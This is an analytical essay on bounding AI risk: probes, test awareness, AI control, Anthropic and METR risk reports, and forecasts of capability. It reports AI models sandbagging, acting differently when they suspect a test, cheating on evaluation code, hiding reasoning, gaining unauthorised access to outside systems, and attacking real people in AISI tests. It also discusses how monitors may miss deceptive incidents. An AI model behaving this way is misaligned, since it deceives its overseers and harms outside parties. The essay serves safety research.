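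*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar scores on the training objective, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines once *C* and *R* exist. The harder question is whether they are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 10,000 conversational turns. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The figure is a poor guide if the mistakes share a cause, because a single misunderstanding with a 1% chance of arising could produce all 10,000. Experiments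 could refute a small *R* by finding many dangerous predictors, but the paper acknowledges that a failure to find any would not confirm that *R* is small.

### What a probe can miss

Testers who can't prove what a model will do can still look for warning signs inside it. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as whether a text is about weapons, from a model's internal activity. Because the probe works only from that activity, its output cannot carry more information about the concept than the activity does. If *I* is the amount of shared information in bits, then

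$$I(\text{activity};\text{concept}) \ge I(\text{probe output};\text{concept})$$

Suppose a yes-or-no concept is true half the time, and a probe correctly classifies 90% of the true cases and 90% of the false ones on fresh examples. This proves that the model's activity carries at least 0.53 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 1, though the model may not be using that information. If the probe does no better than guessing, it proves only that the activity carries at least zero bits, which is always true.

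A probe may miss information because it is in a form the probe can't detect. Most probes are linear: they add up internal signals with fixed weights and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose two of a model's signals differ when a text is dangerous and match when it is harmless. No weighted sum of the two can separate the cases, even though comparing the signals with each other would give the right answer every time.

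As with other audits, a negative result means little without positive controls. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had detectors based on internal activity and still cleared a model that was deliberately underperforming. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early signs that feature interactions can help expose "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when they encounter a trigger. This is evidence that a signal exists, but the method would have to be tested on many more sleeper agents to establish how often it misses one.

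Miss rates can also change with the wording of a prompt. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the stand-in networks that researchers use to translate a model's activity into labelled features. In their opening example, the strongest features for a sentence concern growing a pathogen, but after a synonym is swapped in, the strongest features concern workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would let the request through.

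Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording the input. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In a stand-in network for GPT-2, the overlap in the worst layer fell to 0.27 after a single synonym swap and to 0.05 after a full paraphrase, which leaves about two features in common. In a stand-in network for Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.62 and 0.33. These are upper bounds on the worst-case overlap, since another rewording might lower it further.

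They also calculated a lower bound, but could guarantee survival for only two or three of the 20 features in one layer of GPT-2, even after retraining the stand-in to resist such changes. The guarantee covers only a region built around the altered inputs in that layer, because current verifiers can't track every rewording through a whole model. Some of the features may have changed because GPT-2's own computation did, rather than because of a fault in the stand-in. Swapping in a single synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

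### Stated and unstated test awareness

A model's belief that it is being tested can change its behaviour, so this belief is one of the most important things to read from its internal activity. Testers often measure the share of transcripts that contain a remark such as "this may be a test". If the model means what it writes, that share is a lower bound on how often it suspects a test.

The true share could be much higher. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. In the same tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute warns that test awareness makes such results less reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays Anthropic's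 finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. It did so most in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, it also appeared more aware of tests than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

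A lower bound on awareness is not much help to someone who needs an upper bound on harm. Suppose a model never does harm when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share *a* of test runs but never in real use. If testers see harm at rate *o*, the real rate is

$$p = \frac{o}{1-a}$$

If harm occurs in 1% of test runs, *p* is 1.4% when *a* is 29% and 20% when *a* is 95%. A lower bound of 29% on *a* therefore gives a lower bound of 1.4% on *p*, but no useful upper bound.

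The same problem affects the evidence that newer Claude models behave better. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents attacked real people and organisations 19 times. Claude Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the attacks. AISI later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often and were more likely to say they were being tested. Anthropic ran its own simulation and found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at "concerning rates".

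The newer models may be better behaved, but they could also attack less often because they are more likely to suspect a test. Suppose an old model never suspects a test and attacks in 40% of runs. A new model suspects a test in half its runs, never attacks in those, and attacks in 40% of the rest. Its overall attack rate is only 20%, although it is just as dangerous as the old model when it doesn't suspect a test. Discarding the runs in which the model states its suspicion would fully correct for this only if it always did so.

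Suspecting a test could also make a model more likely to attack, if it thinks that no real person will be harmed. When the institute told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked because it mistakenly believed nobody real would suffer, unless it thought the warning was part of the test.

Researchers can try to measure how test awareness affects a model's behavior by suppressing that awareness. In *The Hawthorne effect in reasoning models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) identified internal activity linked to test awareness in several open models and steered it up or down. This changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests, but the direction of the change differed from model to model. Testers who know that a model suspects a test therefore can't assume that the result makes it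 look safer than it is, so they may not have a one-sided bound.

If harmful behaviour rises from 1% to 8% of runs when testers suppress a model's awareness of being tested, they have found something that the ordinary test missed. They still have to rule out that the steering damaged the model, for example by checking that a random push of the same strength has no such effect. If the rate stays at 1%, they have no upper bound, because they may have suppressed only the part of the awareness that their probe could read, or only the model's habit of mentioning it. The interference might also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fornasiere and others in which language models recognised noise that researchers had added to their internal activity.

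A suitable positive control would be a model trained to misbehave only when it believes nobody is testing it. If suppressing its awareness of being tested brings out the misbehaviour, the technique works on that model. To extend the result to a model whose awareness arose in ordinary training, testers would have to assume that it stores that awareness in much the same way.

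## Bounding harm by assuming the model is hostile

When testers can't put an upper bound on how often a model intends harm, they can assume that it is hostile. In *AI control*, developers make this assumption and work out how much harm the model could do under its safeguards if it were trying to do as much as possible. Banks similarly require two signatures on every large transfer so that they don't have to know which clerks are honest.

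Let *p* be the probability that a model is hostile, and *r* the probability that a hostile model would cause a certain catastrophe despite the safeguards. The risk from hostility is then

$$R = p \times r \le r$$

because *p* can't exceed 1. Suppose *r* is 2%. Someone who thinks *p* is 5% will estimate the risk at 0.1%, and someone who thinks *p* is 50% will estimate it at 1%, but both can agree that it is at most 2%. This bound is loose and covers only deliberate harm, but it does not require anyone to know *p*.

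Someone has to know *r*, or at least an upper bound on it. Developers look for an upper bound by testing their safeguards against a bounding adversary, a stand-in meant to be at least as dangerous as the model. Suppose the stand-in causes harm in 2% of tests. If the model is no more capable than the stand-in, a hostile version of it would succeed at most 2% of the time. If the model is more capable, it could succeed at least 2% of the time, which makes 2% a lower bound rather than an upper bound. The test result is the same in both cases, so the developer needs separate evidence about which is more capable.

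This is still progress if ability is easier to measure than intentions. But if the stand-in is a copy of the model instructed to play the attacker, it may hold back, so sandbagging is again a concern. As models improve, *r* also rises, until even a valid upper bound is too high to reassure anyone. In practice, developers' published risk reports combine limits on ability with judgements about intent.

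### Anthropic's pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Their case relied on three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
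- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The claims about complex work and hidden reasoning are upper bounds on ability, so they would hold even for a hostile model. The claim about goals is a judgement about intent, which a strict worst-case argument would leave out. Bowman and colleagues did not think the general claims were enough, so they also examined nine specific pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) gives strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable and undetected work, but less about harms that a single action could cause. We should expect this, because a model that cannot complete long tasks may still be able to complete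 short ones.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's conclusion but disputes parts of its reasoning. METR thought a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let Opus 4 do hour-long software tasks reliably, so Anthropic's limit of tens of minutes could be too low. METR did not think this changed the conclusion, because a model that could do hour-long tasks would probably still be far from able to carry out dangerous sabotage.

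METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of corrupting safety research or training data. An upper bound on a model's ability rules out such sabotage only if the sabotage requires more ability than the bound allows. METR wrote that current systems could conceivably carry it out if a company took no precautions at all. METR also doubted that the claim about hidden reasoning applied to simple matters, such as recognising a test.

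The review also changed one of the premises. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave things out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

In early 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence against frequent, obvious harms, but they add little to a worst-case argument because a hostile model might not have acted yet.

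### How Anthropic divided the risk in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic rates the risk from *misalignment*, meaning aims or behaviour that developers did not intend, as "low". The security blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the previous rating was "very low".

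Anthropic separates misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that someone creates on purpose. It also separates harms that follow one of eight listed pathways from harms that follow some other route. For natural misalignment on the listed pathways, the risk is roughly a product of three factors:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{misalignment}) \times \text{harm if unchecked} \times P(\text{mitigation fails})$$

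Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment and rates the factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely it is | Harm if unchecked | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely to work |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely to work |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Not rated separately | Low, after allowing for how likely it is | Likely to work |

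By leaving the harm from pervasive misalignment unrated, Anthropic in effect assumes the worst value for that factor. It does not do the same for the probability that such misalignment exists, which it calls "very unlikely", and most of the reassurance in that row comes from this judgment about the model's intent. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 1% and mitigation fails 30% of the time. The chance of unmitigated harm is then 0.3%, but it rises to 30% if we assume that the model is hostile.

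The most important upper limit in the report is on *covert capabilities*, Anthropic's term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight its developers rely on. Anthropic claims that strong covert capabilities are unlikely. If this is wrong, several of its other claims become weaker, because finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none only if models can't hide it. A clean audit, for example, is weak evidence if the model can recognise audits.

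Some of the argument about mitigation also depends on how a model would behave. Anthropic expects that a model trying to do harm inside the company would try repeatedly, that some attempts would be monitored, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being noticed, staff would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten attempts, but only a 20% chance of noticing a single attempt. A worst-case argument can't depend on the model making many attempts.

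Anthropic lists four main limitations of its misalignment assessment. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they might change suddenly as they get larger, they might recognise tests more often, and some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find. Each of these would make the true risk higher than the assessment suggests, so "low" is best read as an estimate and not as an upper bound. (Anthropic also includes a review of the assessment by Claude. Anyone who assumes that the model is hostile would have to disregard it.)

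### METR's agreement and its basis

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After reading material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but made no redactions.

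METR agrees with Anthropic's conclusion for a different reason, so its agreement does not confirm Anthropic's argument. The agreement is also conditional on a limit to what the models can do, and METR had already had trouble finding one. In its 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to develop upper bounds for models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but failed to get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to find the limit of the model's ability.

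METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Its results also fitted the trend set by earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for this conclusion. This is a reasonable estimate of the model's research ability, but sabotage might take less ability than automating a whole research project. The estimate will also become harder to update, because the relevant capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

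### A ceiling from means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to a worst-case argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR then asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

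To cause a given harm, agents would need the means (the ability to do it), a motive (a tendency to attempt it) and an opportunity (safeguards weak enough to let it succeed). All three are necessary, so a low enough upper bound on any one of them rules out the harm. METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. The limit on robust deployments comes from the agents' abilities, so it would hold even if they were hostile.

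This bound depends on METR's judgement of the agents' abilities. METR's June progress report (2026) describes some of the evidence, including eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR also cites "noteworthy absences of evidence", which support an upper bound only if a more capable agent would have left visible signs. However, agents could already recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks.

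METR expected the limit to rise substantially within months, so its conclusion about February and March should not reassure anyone about models in December. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The conclusion also applies only to the four companies that stayed in the pilot. Companies could leave without public notice before they approved the use of their private information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and dropped out.

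### The incidents nobody has found

Motive is the hardest of the three to bound, and much of the evidence for it comes from incidents that people happened to detect. If those incidents are real, their number is a lower bound on the number that occurred.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how such a count can grow. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. The scan had missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January.

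Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Its breadth is reassuring, but there were only four known incidents to test it against. Finding all four gives a 95% lower limit of 47% on the share of incidents that the search catches, so it could still miss about half. This limit is valid only if the four are independent and typical, and all of them happened in tests built by the same partner.

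Outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found the attacks by Mythos 5 described earlier. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and was testing the model without its usual cyber safeguards, so the 21% rate does not apply to ordinary use. But Anthropic had not yet reviewed these transcripts when it published its August report, which rated the expected harm from *known* misalignment as low.

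The incidents people find are also unlikely to be a fair sample. METR plots incidents on a chart according to how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's boundaries and how deceptive it was. More deceptive incidents should be harder to find, so an empty space at the deceptive end of the chart could mean that no such incidents happened or that nobody noticed them.

This is why METR found some of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour reassuring. The model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI detected incidents during internal use and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

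If developers detect much less misbehavior in later models, METR might become *more* concerned, because those models may have learned to evade detection. Suppose a developer detects 50 incidents with one model and 10 with the next. If it detects half of all incidents each time, the true number has fallen from 100 to 20. But if the share it detects has fallen from 50% to 10%, the true number is still 100.

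Under this argument, even a low count of detected incidents is suspicious, but developers can check it by measuring the share of incidents they catch. A fall in detected incidents is good news if the same monitoring still catches as many positive controls as before, and if those controls are as hard to catch as real incidents. METR's 2025 review criticised Anthropic on the second condition. Anthropic's auditors had practised on models whose planted behaviours were broad, common and easily triggered, so their success revealed little about whether they would catch rarer or subtler misalignment.

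For the same reason, catching overt misbehaviour is only modest evidence that a developer would catch a skilled deceiver. METR acknowledges that ordinary pre-release testing cannot check this, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

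## Forecasts used as upper and lower bounds

An upper limit on what today's agents can do holds only until a developer trains a better model, which the developer may use internally before outsiders can test it. To set a limit that holds longer, evaluators have to forecast. METR did this in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and then calculated a worst case for the next six months.

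### A worst case for April 2026

METR wanted to know whether six more months of development at OpenAI could lead to either of two dangers. The first was AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and the second was *rogue replication*, in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of humans and evades attempts to shut it down. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and projected it forward.

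The projection used a *bootstrap*, the same random resampling from which METR calculates its 95% intervals. Each resample gave a slightly different horizon *h* for the model and a slightly different doubling time *d* for OpenAI's models in general. METR also moved the starting date back 60 days, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. The projected horizon *t* days after the release is then

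$$H(t) = h \times 2^{(t+60)/d}$$

For each date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, which only one resample in 40 exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most ways of extrapolating would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its ceiling.

This was well above an ordinary forecast. METR had earlier found that horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently. At those rates, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes grows to between 4.4 and 6.4 hours in five months. If horizons double every four months, the 60-day shift alone raises the projection by about 41%.

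METR argued that a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either danger. Agents would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR also thought a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, because reviewing and correcting an AI's code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If review and correction take a share *s* of the original time, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*, so a share of 10% limits it to ten, though the limit is higher in areas where they take less time. Rogue replication would require an agent to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

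### What the worst case assumed

The 97.5% is the share of resamples that fell below 13 hours 25 minutes, not the probability that OpenAI's models would stay below it, because all the resamples were based on the assumption that horizons would keep growing exponentially at a rate seen in the past. METR acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend. It had also been making forward projections for only about eight months, so it had little evidence of how reliable they were.

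METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, which it did not verify. Among other things, OpenAI told METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results;
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

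OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling. METR had chosen the 60-day shift before receiving this information, and afterwards considered the ceiling justified. Outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the confidential information.

The starting point is another weakness. METR had counted 14 cheating runs as failures and kept seven tasks it suspected were faulty. When it counted successful cheating as success and removed the seven tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval that reached 17.4 hours. The upper end was therefore above the worst case for April even before any growth. With a four-month doubling time, it would pass 20 hours in less than a month.

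METR thought that even these figures were far from concerning. Its reviewers considered the cheating unambiguous, and counting runs with cheating as failures is sensible for an estimate. But the forecast did not allow for the possibility that a model that cheated could also have solved the task honestly, which a worst case arguably should do.

### How a score can be both a floor and a ceiling

A benchmark score is a lower bound on what a model could do on the benchmark's tasks, because a better set-up might raise it. METR treated its projected scores as rough upper bounds on real-world capability and impact. The two readings are compatible because the upper bound concerns what a model could do in ordinary, untidy conditions rather than on the benchmark.

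Let *L* be the measured time horizon. Suppose better elicitation would multiply it by *g*, and the difficulties of real work would divide it by *m*. The horizon on real work is then

$$r = L \times \frac{g}{m}$$

The measured time horizon is an upper bound on the horizon for real work only if real-work conditions shorten it by at least as large a factor as better elicitation would lengthen it. Suppose the measured horizon is three hours and better elicitation would double it to six. The bound holds if real-work conditions cut those six hours to a quarter, leaving 1.5 hours, but fails if they cut them by only a third, leaving four. Unlike the lower bound, this upper bound depends on experience with earlier systems.

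METR had some good evidence that *m* was large. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early-2025 study, experienced open-source developers gained little or no productivity from AI, although the best models already had horizons of about an hour. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Newsroom America reports a similar weakness in METR's newest tests, where models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

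Some evidence points in the other direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra describes agents writing a C compiler and porting a large game, which would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but much better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. The tasks were very precisely specified, and for such tasks *m* may be less than one. Some kinds of hacking are also precisely specified, because an attacker can easily tell whether a break-in has worked. Failures with vending machines are therefore poor evidence of a ceiling on agents' ability to do those kinds of hacking.

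### How the forecast turned out

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so its later results are not directly comparable with the forecast. On the new suite, it obtained these horizons for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
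| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes |

All four are far below 13 hours 25 minutes. The new suite raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 46%. Raising the forecast by the same proportion gives about 19.6 hours, which makes the comparison even more favourable. But the 20-hour ceiling is based on how long a task takes a person, so changing the suite is no reason to raise it. If METR had used the new suite from the start, its worst-case forecast might have left almost no safety margin.

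The adjustment is rough because the new tasks also changed the trend. METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. The difference may come partly from which models it re-tested and partly from the new tasks' different range of difficulty. Resampling the old tasks would not fully reveal an error shared by all of them.

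According to Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, GPT-5.4's horizon rises to about 13 hours if runs that exploited the test code count as successes. That is still just below the original worst case. By late June, after the forecast period, METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours by its standard method, though that figure depended heavily on how cheating was treated.

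METR's list in May still had no horizon for GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model, but only on hacking tasks, six of which were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and solved the sixth every time without the limit.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's estimated doubling time for horizons on its hacking tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then substantially exceeded both trends. Before these results, the February trend looked stable, because leaving out any one model would have moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI does not know whether the two models represent a lasting acceleration, and it describes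 its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

This shows that the assumption that the trend wouldn't break could fail within about six months in a skill closely related to software, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 exceeded METR's 20-hour ceiling for software tasks. A constant growth rate is also harder to assume once AI speeds up its own development, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found was probably happening.

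None of METR's published measurements contradicts the forecast, but this is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because almost any cautious forecast would have passed the same test. Extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon on the new suite at the slower, seven-month doubling time gives about 6.5 hours after five months, close to the best result in the table.

The forecast covered only OpenAI, so METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't refute it. However, 13 hours 25 minutes would have been wrong as a limit for the whole industry. Because 16 hours is only a lower bound, we can't tell from it whether Mythos Preview passed the adjusted limit of 19.6 hours.

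In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest horizon across the industry at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. If the working week that Faisal relayed in November means 40 hours, the outcome matched the January forecast's 80th percentile and was well below the revised guess, though METR had changed its suite again by then.

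### Ceilings on the computing power AI needs

Longer-range forecasts estimate bounds on the computation needed to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An upper bound serves as a warning because, if computing power keeps growing, it gives a latest date by which such AI should be possible. It cannot show that a model trained with less computation is safe, because the true requirement may be far lower.

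Cotra proposed the best-known ceiling in 2020, in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so researchers who search deliberately should not need more computation than evolution used. Cotra estimated that animal brains have been computing for about a billion years, or very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. On average, the animals alive at any moment did about as much computation as 10²¹ tiny worms, each performing 10⁴ operations a second. The total is

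$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

This *evolution anchor* is a soft upper bound. It counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Evolution may also have produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Even if only one planet in a million ever produced intelligent life, the people on that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded there. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, and reserved another 10% for the possibility that none of the report's anchors would be high enough.

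Nothing has contradicted the upper bound since, but it has been too high to be informative. The largest training runs of 2025 used a few times 10²⁶ operations, and the evolution anchor is more than 100 trillion times larger. With training compute still that far below the bound, models progressed from completing tasks that take people seconds to completing tasks that take hours. In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

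Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch derived a different ceiling in *The Direct Approach* (2023), using the statistics of text instead of biology. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss can't fall below some value *E*, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The remaining gap, *L*(*C*) − *E* for a model trained with *C* operations, is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets for telling human writing from the model's. A judge who starts at even odds becomes 90% sure after about

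$$k = \frac{\ln 9}{L(C)-E}$$

tokens. If *k* is longer than a scientific paper, even an ideal judge would struggle to tell the model's papers from a scientist's, and the model could arguably do the scientist's work. This gives an upper bound because a model might do useful research long before it could imitate people so closely.

Under DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, which relates loss to computation, the gap shrinks in proportion to *C* to the power −0.154, so multiplying *k* by ten takes about three million times as much computation. For a paper of 5,000 tokens, the estimate is roughly 4 × 10⁴¹ operations. Barnett and Besiroglu also allow for real judges being less perceptive than ideal ones. If people need ten times as much text to tell the difference, the requirement falls to about 10³⁵ operations.

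These figures are less precise than they look. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla law to data reconstructed from DeepMind's paper and got different constants, which lower the ideal-judge figure from 4 × 10⁴¹ to about 10³⁸, a factor of more than 3,000. The two fits' values of *E* also differ by 0.13, roughly 300 times the gap of about 0.0004 that matters for a 5,000-token paper. And a model trained according to the original law would need around 10²² tokens of text, far more than people have ever written.

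The approach is also dated because it is based on models that learn by imitating text. Developers have since greatly improved their models by using reinforcement learning and letting them reason for longer before answering, and the scaling law covers neither method. Both methods make it more likely that the true requirement is below the ceiling, but they also make the ceiling less useful for predicting when a model will reach a given ability.

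### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Some forecasts of catastrophe are lower bounds because they count only one way it could happen. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI agents that plan strategically | 65% |
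| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still seem worth deploying | 40% |
| Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

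Multiplying the six gives about 5%. As Carlsmith acknowledges, the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises were false. For example, an AI might take power although building a safe one was not much harder. The total probability therefore includes other routes:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{this route}) + P(\text{all other routes}) \ge P(\text{this route})$$

Someone who considers a 5% chance of catastrophe unacceptable can conclude that the risk is too high without estimating the risk from the other routes. For someone whose limit is 10%, the 5% figure doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable.

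The bound's reliability depends on the six probabilities, which are judgements. Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the argument, and their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Carlsmith later raised the original figure to above 10%.

A common objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the result too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples is a 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination the next year. People hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and small errors compound. If someone understates each of six probabilities by a tenth of its value, the product is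 53% of what it should be.

People also tend to forget that later premises are often more likely if the earlier ones are true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Before anyone knows which is the case, each premise has a 60% chance. Multiplying six of those 60% chances together gives 4.7%, but the correct probability that all six are true is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 26.6%. Learning that the first premise is true makes it more likely that AI is hard to control, which raises the second premise's chance from 60% to 75%.

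Carlsmith avoids the second mistake in principle by conditioning each probability on the earlier premises, although it takes discipline to imagine each premise as already true. If the product is still too low, it is a valid but weak lower bound. The error is serious when readers take the product as an estimate of the total risk or as an upper bound. If any of the six probabilities is too high, the product may not be a lower bound.

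### Computing power as a legal threshold

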